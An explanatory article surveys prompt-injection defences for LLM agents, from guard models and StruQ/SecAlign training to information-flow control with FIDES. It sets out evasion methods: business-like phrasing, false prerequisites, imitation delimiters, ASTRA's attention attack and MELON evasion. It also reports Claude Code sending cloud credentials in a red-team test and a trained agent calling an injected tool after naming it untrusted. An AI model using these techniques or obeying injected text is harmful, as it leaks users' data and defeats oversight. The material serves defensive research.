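These results can't be used to rank the defences because the researchers mostly kept each defence's original benchmark and chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work against it. The table's guard model results are for agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro, while its MELON result is for Llama 3.3 70B and an attacker who knew how MELON works. When the attacker didn't know this, the ASR against MELON was 76%.

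The guard models can be compared more directly, because Nasr and colleagues ran the same search against each of them on 80 AgentDojo cases, leaving out the Banking suite. For Protect AI's detector, they dropped some attacker goals because the detector deleted the secret the attacker wanted, having misclassified it as an attack. The next table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with those for GPT-5 Mini in the last column.

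| Guard | Clean utility | Static ASR | Search ASR | Median queries to first success | Search ASR, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

PIGuard gave the most protection but roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Prompt Guard barely reduced the agent's utility but stopped very little, even of the static attack. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the more protective detectors would keep their advantage at a false alarm rate low enough for practical use.

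As with IterInject, part of the increase over the static ASR comes from the number of tries, up to 800 per case. The attacker also saw the classifier's verdict and confidence score after each try. Anyone can get this feedback from the three open classifiers by downloading them. PIGuard raised the median number of queries only from 13 to 46, and a program can send 46 queries very quickly.

As a group, people did even better than the search. On 29 combinations of task, defence and model that both attempted, the search succeeded on 69%, and at least one person succeeded on every one. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each combination and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

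The share of human submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of a guard's effect, because it also depends on who entered each challenge and how often they resubmitted. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with Prompt Guard switched on and 9.3% with no defence, though Prompt Guard is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Each comparison also covered only one pair of tasks.

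None of the twelve defences uses rules enforced outside the model to control data flows or tool calls. MELON comes closest because code compares the tool calls from its two runs, but the result still depends on the model's output in the second run. Nasr and colleagues deliberately skipped defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an attack on such a defence would certainly fail. They add that these defences suit only a limited set of tasks. Their results therefore provide strong evidence about probabilistic defences but little about deterministic ones.

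### Which attacks get through

The search included encodings, foreign languages, unusual file formats and fake system logs. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategies. The successful texts mostly exploited a gap in how the particular defence works.

Attacks can get past guard models when they are phrased as routine business requests. One text that Protect AI's detector missed presented the attacker's action as a standard office procedure when rescheduling a meeting. It didn't tell the model to ignore earlier instructions, and it contained nothing obviously harmful. A classifier that flagged it would also flag a lot of ordinary office mail.

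A better classifier would not fully solve this, because the same words can be harmless or malicious depending on the circumstances. An email asking for the Project X summary to be sent to an outside auditor is a normal request if it comes from the finance department, but an attempted theft if it comes from a stranger who controls the auditor's address. A classifier that sees only the text must classify both emails the same way.

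**False prerequisites.** The attacker writes that the agent must do something else, such as log the access or confirm a contact, before it can complete the user's request. The attacker's action then appears to serve the user's goal. Sandwiching fails here because repeating the user's request gives the model another reason to complete the supposed first step.

**Redefined tasks.** To get past DataSentinel, the attacker had to make the application's model switch tasks, for example from judging sentiment to detecting spam, while the detecting LLM still repeated the key. The successful text presented sentiment as a clue to whether a message is spam, so the new task looked like a version of the old one. The attacker didn't need to learn the key, and the application's model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

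MELON runs the model once on the user's real task and once on a summarising task, and assumes that an injection will cause the same tool call in both runs. An attacker who knows this can write an instruction that applies only during the real task and tells the model to do something harmless when it is summarising. Some texts had this effect by chance, so the search succeeded against MELON without using any information about how it works.

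Guards that consider context might close some of these gaps. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, trained a guard on context-aware examples and report far fewer missed attacks and false alarms on their own test sets. *WebAgentGuard* runs alongside web-browsing agents and is trained to reason about a page's code and appearance. Context gives a guard more information to judge with, but the guard is still a model reading text that the attacker wrote.

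### A public contest over email

The LLMail-Inject challenge tested guards in a setting close to the Project X example. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), many of them at Microsoft, built a simulated email assistant and invited the public to write a single email that would make it send a message to a given address. At the hardest of the four levels, the message also had to contain a confidential figure from another email. Participants knew which defences were in place but could not see the assistant's output. In two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 submissions.

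The organisers tested Spotlighting and three detectors. Prompt Shields is Microsoft's commercial text classifier. TaskTracker compares the model's internal activations before and after the model processes the emails, looking for signs that the model has changed task. The LLM judge is a general LLM prompted to flag injections. The organisers initially set the thresholds so that each classifier flagged fewer than 5% of harmless test texts.

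| Defence | Teams that succeeded at the hardest level (GPT-4o-mini) | Average tries before first success | Attacks caught afterwards, phase 1 | Attacks caught afterwards, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60% | 89 | 60% | 43% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% | 90% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 99% | 97% |
| All together | 17% | – | – | – |

Fewer than 1% of submissions in phase 1 succeeded, but 60% of the teams that attempted the hardest level against the text classifier eventually solved it. The low success rate per submission therefore gave little protection against persistent attackers, although the averages in the table cover only the teams that succeeded.

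The last two columns come from a later test on submissions that had made the assistant call its email tool. With a stricter threshold that produced no false alarms on the organisers' harmless emails, the text classifier caught about 60% of the attacks from phase 1 and less than half of those from phase 2, when a blocklist stopped participants from reusing earlier attacks. An updated version did slightly better, catching 68% and 49%. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that real emails usually contain instructions and that many of the attacks read like ordinary work email.

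Later models were still vulnerable when the organisers replayed the collected attacks with no guard in place. The ASR was 58% for GPT-4o and about 23% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. GPT-5's ASR had been at most 0.2% on the fixed-template agent benchmarks. Newer models resisted better, at least on a single try. Of 500 new attacks that GPT-5.4 wrote from a list of the participants' techniques, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2.

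### Does stacking guards help?

Combining defences helped in LLMail-Inject. With all the defences active, 17% of teams solved the hardest level, compared with 32% for the LLM judge alone. In phase 2, nobody got past the combined defences when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had changed several defences at once by then, so they could not tell which change mattered.

However, the benefit was smaller than a simple calculation would suggest. If guards made independent mistakes, their miss rates would multiply. In the later test on phase 1 attacks, the text classifier missed 39.6%, a newer version of TaskTracker 11.9% and the LLM judge 0.6%. Together they should have missed

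0.396 × 0.119 × 0.006 ≈ 0.03%

Together, the guards missed about 0.2% of attacks, roughly seven times as many as they would if their failures were independent. An attack that gets past one guard is more likely than average to get past the next, perhaps because all of them have difficulty detecting attacks that look like ordinary requests. The LLM judge provided most of the protection, catching 99.4% of attacks on its own.

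The 0.2% figure was measured only on attacks that people had already written, many of them aimed at a single defence. Nasr and colleagues report that their adaptive attacks still worked against several guards combined, though they give no separate success rate for combinations. Combining guards also adds false alarms. Three guards that each flag 2% of harmless texts will together flag about 6%, if their errors are independent and one flag is enough to block a text.

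### The case for guard models

Guard models are easy to add because they need no access to the agent model's weights and no redesign of the application. A small classifier takes about 15 milliseconds per text. An LLM judge is much more accurate on realistic attacks but slower and more expensive.

Guard models also stop many attacks. In phase 1 of LLMail-Inject, about 41,000 submissions made the assistant call its email tool, and the detectors flagged about 34,000 of these. About 19% of all flagged submissions triggered the tool, compared with 4% of unflagged ones. Disguising an instruction well enough to pass the guard may therefore make the agent less likely to follow it, although the unflagged group also includes submissions from levels where Spotlighting was the only defence.

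Nasr and colleagues broke every guard they tried, but they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. An alarm can be valuable even if the attack would have failed, because defenders learn that someone is trying. Microsoft sends Prompt Shields alerts to the same console that its customers' security teams use for other threats, and it updates the classifier as new techniques appear.

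## Can a model be trained to ignore injected instructions?

A guard model leaves the agent's own model as easy to hijack as before. Developers can also train the agent's model to treat the stranger's email as information and never as instructions. This training has made injections much less likely to succeed, but attackers have got past every version described below in at least some tests.

### StruQ: separate places for instructions and data

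Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, tried to give LLMs the protection that parameterised queries give databases. Their idea was to let the developer pass the instruction and the data separately. Training a new model from scratch for this would have cost millions of dollars, so they combined ordinary code with fine-tuning of existing models:

1. Code called the front end puts the developer's instruction and the untrusted data into a fixed template. The delimiters between them consist of reserved tokens, which have no other use.
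2. A filter deletes any text in the data that would turn into a reserved token. It repeats until nothing changes, because deleting one forged delimiter can join up the two halves of another.
3. Fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions in the instruction part and to ignore any in the data part.

Half of the training examples are ordinary tasks, which keep the model useful. In a quarter, the researchers add an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the remaining quarter, they put a fake answer and fake delimiters before the added instruction, so that the original task looks finished and a new one seems to begin. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to answer the real instruction in every example.

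The filter deterministically removes every reserved token from the data, whatever the attacker writes. However, an attacker can use imitations that the filter doesn't remove, such as a delimiter with a typo. The best imitation worked in 96% of cases on an undefended model and in 1% after StruQ's fine-tuning. That protection comes from the training, so it isn't guaranteed.

In the 2024 tests, the injected instruction was to print a fixed word, and the researchers counted how often the model printed it across 208 tasks. They used hand-written attacks and two automated search methods, TAP and GCG, which Hofer and colleagues later used against agents.

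| Attack | Llama-7B, undefended | Llama-7B with StruQ | Mistral-7B, undefended | Mistral-7B with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake answer with the real delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| TAP | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| GCG | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

StruQ stopped nearly all the hand-written attacks, which resembled its training examples. The automated searches succeeded more often because they tailored the text to each task. About two thirds of the texts TAP generated against the StruQ models were closely related in meaning to the real instruction, whereas the training examples contained unrelated instructions. Chen and colleagues required that the system never execute instructions in the data, and they concluded that StruQ was not yet fully secure.

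### SecAlign: learning from pairs of answers

SecAlign, which came later in 2024, keeps the special delimiters and the filter but changes the training. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) describes the new training as preference optimisation. Each training example contains an injection, a good answer that follows the real instruction, and a bad answer that follows the injected one. In the Project X example, the good answer would be a call that sends the summary to the manager, and the bad answer would be a call that forwards the private message.

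SecAlign trains on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a general method from 2023. The standard DPO loss for one example, which the training tries to make as small as possible, is

loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln( *p*(good) ÷ *p*<sub>0</sub>(good) ) − ln( *p*(bad) ÷ *p*<sub>0</sub>(bad) ) ] )

- *p*(good) and *p*(bad) are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the two answers, after reading the prompt with the injection in it.
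- *p*<sub>0</sub>(good) and *p*<sub>0</sub>(bad) are the same probabilities from a frozen copy of the model, made before this training began. The ratios therefore measure how far the training has moved each answer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive constant. The larger it is, the less the model has to move away from the frozen copy to reach a given loss.

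At the start, both ratios are 1, so the bracket is zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and divides that of the bad answer by 1,000, the bracket rises to about 7.6. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.38. Supervised fine-tuning only raises the probability of the good answer, while DPO also lowers that of the bad answer.

In its developers' tests, SecAlign cut the success rates of hand-written attacks and GCG to nearly zero. StruQ had done the same for hand-written attacks. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks raised the success rate against Meta SecAlign, a later release in the same family, from 2% to 96%.

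### The instruction hierarchy

StruQ has two levels of authority, one for instructions and one for data. The instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, ranks the developer's system message highest, then the user's message, then the output of tools. Training teaches the model to follow the higher-ranking text when instructions conflict. OpenAI deployed the scheme in GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model released that year.

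The hierarchy can only help if the attacker's text arrives at a low level. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup steps but included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Training the model to put the user first would not have stopped this direct injection, because the instructions came from the user.

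### Why training gives no guarantee

Training lowers a model's average loss on a sample of attacks, in the hope that the model will also resist attacks outside the sample. This doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore injected instructions, because a guarantee would have to cover every email a stranger could write.

The training examples can include only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>125</sup> different strings of 25 tokens. Models do generalise well beyond their training examples, as StruQ's results on unseen hand-written attacks show, but the only way to find out how a model behaves on a new kind of string is to try it. A low loss on the training examples puts no upper limit on the probability of the bad answer on other strings.

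Even with reserved delimiters, the instruction and the stranger's email reach the model as one sequence of tokens, any of which can affect the result. The model separates the two only through a learned tendency, which other tokens can outweigh, much as the style of a text outweighed its role tags in Ye and colleagues' tests.

DPO never reduces the probability of the bad answer to zero, even on the training examples. The last step of the model's calculation gives every token a probability above zero, and the training loss approaches zero but never reaches it. In practice, this matters less than how the model handles strings outside the training sample, because a probability of one in a billion is harmless if the attacker can't raise it. The 2025 re-tests showed how far attackers could raise it.

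### A wider test of the 2024 defences

In the original studies, the injection mostly told the model to print one fixed word. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested the published StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two benchmarks with more varied tasks. One combined seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, into 4,900 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. The other had 1,000 pairs made from multiple-choice exam questions.

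They also adapted the attack to get around the filter, which stops an attacker from using the reserved delimiters. They searched the model's vocabulary for the ordinary tokens with embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model) most similar to those of the delimiters, and used these tokens as imitations.

Each cell below gives the score for the language tasks, then for the exam questions. The clean column shows how well the model does the user's task without an attack. The other columns show how well it does the attacker's task, so lower scores are better.

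| Model | Clean | Hand-written attack | GCG | GCG with imitation delimiters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.65 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.54 / 0.35 | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.48 / 0.34 | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

Training still gave good protection against the hand-written attack. Jia and colleagues take the scores of 0.10 and 0.14 on the exam questions as a sign that the attack retains some effect, but those scores may be due to chance. A model that ignores the injection but gets the user's question wrong can still happen to choose the attacker's answer. With four options and 35% accuracy, this would occur about a fifth of the time if the errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options.

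The GCG scores come from small samples, 50 pairs of language tasks and 25 pairs of exam questions, but they are too high to be due to chance. StruQ failed on every pair against the adapted attack. SecAlign did better but still failed on most of the exam questions.

Both defences also made the model less useful, though their developers had reported little or no loss. The developers had compared each defended model with an undefended one fine-tuned in a similar way, and the two did about equally well against an old reference model. When Jia and colleagues compared the defended models directly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a judge preferred StruQ's answers only 21.6% of the time and SecAlign's 36.4%. Some of this loss may come from the fine-tuning data rather than the defence, since fine-tuning on a small public dataset can make a polished commercial model worse.

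The same study found no such loss in GPT-4o mini, which is trained to follow an instruction hierarchy, but it also found little protection. The model scored 0.71 and 0.73 on the users' tasks with no attack, and 0.68 and 0.75 on the attackers' tasks under the hand-written attack. It did the attackers' tasks about as well as it normally did the users'. The study didn't test a version of the model without this training, so its results don't show how much the hierarchy helped.

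### An attack on the model's attention

GCG had seemed to fail against SecAlign in the original tests, and Pandya and colleagues asked whether this was due to a strong defence or a weak attack. On 50 examples, they replaced GCG's estimates of promising token substitutions with random guesses, and the search did about as well. Hofer and colleagues found the same on agents.

Their own attack, ASTRA, makes use of how the model works. An LLM contains more than a thousand attention heads. Before the model outputs a token, each head divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens so far, and tokens with more weight have more influence. Pandya and colleagues reasoned that a model would follow the injected instruction if it paid attention to nothing else. For each head, ASTRA tries to minimise

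1 − (the head's total weight on the injected instruction)

This is zero when the head ignores everything else, including the user's request. The attack has three stages:

1. It measures how much a small change in each head would affect the probability of the attacker's chosen output. It drops the least sensitive 75% of heads and counts the others in proportion to their sensitivity.
2. For 350 rounds, it swaps tokens placed around the injected instruction to draw the heads' attention towards it.
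3. For another 150 rounds, it runs ordinary GCG, starting from the best text so far.

Pandya and colleagues ran ASTRA and plain GCG on the same 40 tasks against two models with SecAlign. They gave both attacks the same number of rounds and varied how many tokens each could change.

| Tokens the attack can change | Llama-3-8B, GCG | Llama-3-8B, ASTRA | Mistral-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
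| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

The defence depended heavily on an assumption about how many tokens the attacker could add. SecAlign's evaluation had allowed 20, all after the injected instruction. Adding five more before the instruction nearly tripled ASTRA's success rate on the Llama model, though their position may have mattered as well as their number. An attacker writing an email has no reason to stop at 20 or 25 tokens.

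StruQ did worse. With the original 20 tokens, GCG alone succeeded on 23 of the 40 tasks with Llama and 28 with Mistral. ASTRA then succeeded on 8 of the remaining 17 tasks with Llama and 10 of the remaining 12 with Mistral, bringing the total success rates to 78% and 95%.

With only 40 tasks, each percentage could be off by about 15 points, so the small differences in the table mean little. ASTRA also needs the model's weights and the full text of the prompt, and here it aimed only to make the model print a fixed word. A stranger who writes to somebody's assistant would not know the user's exact request, and stealing a private message requires an output that the attacker can't specify in advance. The study therefore doesn't show that SecAlign fails 80% of the time in ordinary use, but it does refute the idea that training taught the model a firm separation between instructions and data, since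 a few well-chosen tokens in the data could undo it.

### Training the model to check its own steps

By 2026, researchers had started to train models directly against adaptive attacks. One method is to have an LLM write attacks, then train the agent's model on those that succeed. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the attacking LLM settled on two templates that worked and kept producing variations of them, because it was rewarded only for success. Training on these attacks lowered the success rate of similar ones, but raised the success rate of one unseen kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

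Their own defence, RETA, is meant to correct this in two stages. In the first, the attacking LLM also earns a reward for varying its injections. Another LLM names the strategy behind each injection, and software compares it with a growing dictionary of known strategies. The reward is larger when the dictionary explains less of the new injection.

In the second stage, the agent's model practises on the successful attacks by reinforcement learning. Before each tool call, it writes out its reasoning. It earns rewards for three things:

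- The agent does not carry out the attacker's goal.
- The agent completes the user's task.
- The reasoning identifies any attempt to redirect the agent and justifies the next tool calls from the user's request alone. An LLM judge scores this.

In the Project X example, the user asked the model to send the manager a summary, so the model should treat forwarding a private message as outside the task. This check doesn't depend on the wording of the stranger's email, which the attacker can change at will.

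He and colleagues tested RETA on AgentDojo, with training tasks from different suites. They used 420 cases with static attacks and 97 clean tasks, and ran six black-box adaptive attacks on 40 cases where the undefended model was already vulnerable. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

| Defence | Static ASR | Average adaptive ASR | Utility under adaptive attack | Clean utility |
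|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Meta SecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 69.2% | 64.9% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |

RETA and Meta SecAlign performed almost equally against static attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded 7 times in 240 runs against RETA and 30 times against Meta SecAlign. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was too small to mean much, with 9 successes against RETA and 12 against Meta SecAlign. The most successful attack on RETA was a genetic search like the one Nasr and colleagues used. It succeeded on 3 of 40 Qwen cases, but with so few cases, the true rate could be as high as about 20%.

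Varied attacks and reasoning both seem to have helped. When the researchers trained the Qwen model by reinforcement learning on static attacks alone, the genetic search succeeded in 50% of cases. Training on the varied attacks reduced this to 17.5%, and the full method reduced it to 7.5%.

RETA may not hold up as well against a determined attacker. He and colleagues' adaptive attacks hijacked the undefended Qwen model only 32.1% of the time on average, even though they chose cases where it was already vulnerable. Nasr and colleagues' search eventually succeeded in every case against an undefended agent with a much larger model. They also reached a 96% success rate against Meta SecAlign, far above the 12.5% in He and colleagues' tests. The models and tests differ, but the comparison suggests that He and colleagues' attacks were fairly weak. All six were also black-box, so their study doesn't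 show how RETA would fare against an attack like ASTRA.

In some of the remaining failures, the model stated that the injected goal was untrusted and then called the tool that carried it out. Nothing in the agent forced the call to match the written reasoning. In others, the model was overcautious and rejected details from a tool result that the user's task required, leaving the task unfinished. Writing out the reasoning also makes the agent slower and uses more tokens.

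### What developers report for frontier models

The trained models in these studies are small. Frontier models now resist single injections far better, according to figures from their developers. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 had an ASR of roughly 0.1% after a single attempt and around 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm.

If the attempts were independent, a rate of 0.1% would give 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5%. Rounding could explain this difference by itself, because a true single-attempt rate of 0.055% also rounds to 0.1% and would give about 5.4%. Other Claude models show a clearer pattern:

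| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Forecast if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.7, Gray Swan | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
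| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's account of the model's February 2026 system card, the developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. The figures for the two newest models in the table come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

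In every row, repeated attempts raise the attack success rate less than the formula predicts, probably because the test scenarios differ in difficulty. If the attacker had had a 4.7% chance per attempt against Opus 4.5 in every scenario, it would have failed all 100 attempts in fewer than 1% of scenarios, but it did so in 37%. In these tests, the differences between scenarios affected success rates more than anything the attackers learned from failure.

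This is only mildly reassuring for defenders. Persistence still raised the attack success rate about fifty-fold for Opus 4.7 and tenfold for Opus 5, and an attacker needs to find only one of the easy scenarios.

### Comparing the published figures

The newer benchmark also covers other companies' models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.8% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 2.0% against Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly better than GPT-5.5, so newer models aren't necessarily more resistant to injection. The tenfold difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, both capable models, suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal, probably including how they train their models.

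Anthropic has an interest in the outcome and helped build the benchmark. It worked with Gray Swan and two government institutes, one British and one American, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site that summarises coverage of the Opus 5 system card. The benchmark covers 28 scenarios and uses 1,130 attacks. If the 15 attempts all come from this fixed collection, the test measures resistance to static attacks, and an attacker who adapts to Opus 5 could do better. TechFeed also reports that the benchmark replaced Gray Swan's older one because Claude models had nearly reached the limit of what it could measure. The result for Opus 4.7 therefore isn't comparable with those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

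The setting can matter more than the model, so a single attack success rate for a model would hide differences between settings. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, with no safeguards, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the agent operated a computer through a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

Published attack success rates often reflect defences outside the model as well as its training. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. Of the attacks that the model encountered, 8.0% succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. For Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, VentureBeat's report on the May 2026 system card gives a rate per attempt of 31.5% with training alone and 0.5% with safeguards. The two tests probably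 used attacks of different strength, since otherwise the newer model would be much worse. In both tests, the safeguards cut the success rate by more than 80%.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the Opus 5 browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, this result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Attacks on the earlier Opus 4.8 also failed in all 129 environments with safeguards on and extended reasoning off, but some succeeded when extended reasoning was on. A perfect score in one configuration therefore doesn't guarantee the same score in another.

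OpenAI's published test for GPT-5.5 is narrower. VentureBeat describes it as a single section of the system card on known attacks against connectors, which link the model to outside services. A good score is little evidence of how well the model resists new attacks. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Anthropic writes that protection in the model layer "will never be 100% effective".

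### Is a very low rate good enough?

Most security measures are imperfect, and people use them anyway. Spam filters miss some spam, and employees sometimes fall for fraudulent emails. An attack success rate of 0.1% might therefore be acceptable for an agent that does unimportant work.

The answer depends on how much damage a successful injection does. At a 0.1% success rate, an injection that wastes a dollar's worth of the user's time costs a tenth of a cent per attempt on average, and one that triggers a $50,000 payment costs $50. If an attacker makes up to 100 attempts on the payment agent and stops after one success, the expected loss is about $2,500 to $3,000, assuming Opus 4.7's success rate over 100 attempts carries over.

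An average rate also hides how failures cluster. Many customers run the same model, so a text that works on one person's assistant may work on thousands of others. A 0.1% risk may be tolerable for a single user, but the company that supplies the assistant has to consider that an attacker could find a text that works on most of its customers' assistants and send it to all of them. The published rates can't show how likely that is, because they average over texts that mostly fail.

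The stakes of a task are also easy to misjudge, because they depend on the assistant's permissions as well as the user's request. The Project X assistant can read the whole mailbox and write to anyone, so a successful injection can do both even if the user only asked for a summary of their emails. If the assistant could only show its summary to the user, the worst result would be a misleading summary, and an attack success rate of 0.1% might well be fine. That limit on the damage would hold however badly the training failed, because the assistant would have no tool for sending email.

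## How does information-flow control work in an agent?

An assistant with no tool for sending email can't leak the private message, but it can't send the manager a summary either. Information-flow control (IFC) lets the assistant keep its email tool but limits what it may do with the tool based on what it has read so far. Code outside the model labels each piece of data the agent reads, carries the labels along as the agent works, and checks them before each tool call.

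### Labels and how they combine

A label has two parts. The integrity part records whether data is trusted, and data is untrusted if an outsider could have written it. The confidentiality part records who may read the data. In the simplest scheme, data is either public or secret. *SPA* (2026) links confidentiality and integrity to two older models of computer security. For confidentiality, the model is Bell–LaPadula, which keeps sensitive data away from unauthorised destinations. For integrity, it is Biba, which keeps untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy inputs.

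Labels are ordered from less to more restrictive. Trusted comes below untrusted, and public comes below secret. Data may move up this order but not down. For example, code can safely treat public data as secret, but treating secret data as public would leak it. Costa and colleagues also use a richer scheme, in which the confidentiality part of the label is a list of permitted readers, and a shorter list is more restrictive.

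When an agent combines data from two sources, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔. This is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both:

- trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
- public ⊔ secret = secret
- {A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}, because only people who could read both sources may read the result

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article from the FIDES team, gives an office example. Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the sales but isn't authorised to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, only {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex} may read anything it writes, so it can't send Marco a reply without a human's approval. Nobody attacks the agent in this example, so the labels would have caught an ordinary mistake.

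### The context label and the check

Code can follow data through an ordinary program line by line, but it can't tell which parts of a prompt influenced a language model's output. IFC systems therefore usually assume that everything did. The code keeps one label for the whole context and updates it with every new message:

context label ← context label ⊔ label of the new message

The model's next output, including any tool call and its arguments, gets the context label. A tool call's result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any data the tool read.

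Under this rule, the context label can only become more restrictive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result label explosion, where every piece of data eventually carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. One remedy Costa and colleagues mention is to find the messages that influenced a response and have the model rewrite it from those alone, which can justify a less restrictive label. They leave this out of their system for simplicity.

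Before each tool call, the code applies a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic ones:

1. **Consequential actions.** The code runs a call that has consequences, such as a payment, only if the call and all its arguments are trusted.
2. **Confidentiality.** The code sends data to a set of recipients *R* only if all of them are among the data's permitted readers *S*, or *R* ⊆ *S*.

If the agent enforced only the confidentiality policy, an injection could still make it send an email, but only to people already allowed to read the contents. If it enforced only the integrity policy, it could share secret data, but only when nothing untrusted had influenced the decision, so the user probably intended it.

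### Project X with the checks switched on

Costa and colleagues use "planner" to mean the part of an agent that decides what to do next. A basic planner puts every tool result straight into the model's context, as in the agent loop described earlier.

Suppose the assistant finds two emails about Project X. One is a progress report from a colleague, copied to the manager, and the other is the stranger's email. The company trusts authenticated internal email, and the code treats an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers.

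| What enters the context | Its label | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and user's request | Trusted, anyone | Trusted, anyone |
| Colleague's report | Trusted, {user, colleague, manager} | Trusted, {user, colleague, manager} |
| Stranger's email | Untrusted, {user, stranger} | Untrusted, {user} |

If the injection works, the model requests a call that would send the private message to the outsider. The code blocks the call because the context is untrusted. The confidentiality policy would also block it, since the outsider is not a permitted reader.

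If the injection fails, the model requests a call that sends the summary to the manager. The code blocks this call too, for the same two reasons. The context is still untrusted, and the manager never received the stranger's email, so she isn't a permitted reader of text that may draw on it. The labels record what could have influenced a call, whether or not it did, so a stranger could block the summary with a harmless email that mentions Project X.

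### How FIDES keeps the context trusted

FIDES gets round this problem by keeping the stranger's text out of the planning model's context. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans and calls tools, while a second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. With FIDES, the Project X task goes as follows:

1. The planning model requests the emails. Its context is still trusted.
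2. The code compares the label on each part of the result with the context label. If a part is more restrictive, the code stores it in a variable, which is a named slot in memory, and puts only the variable's name into the context. The planning model sees that there is an email but not what the stranger wrote.
3. The planning model asks the quarantined model to summarise the variables. The code stores the summary in a new variable and labels it untrusted.
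4. The planning model requests an email to the manager and gives the name of the summary variable as the body.
5. The code replaces the name with the summary and checks the call. The decision to send an email and the choice of recipient both come from a trusted context. Only the body is untrusted, and the policy can allow that. The code sends the email.

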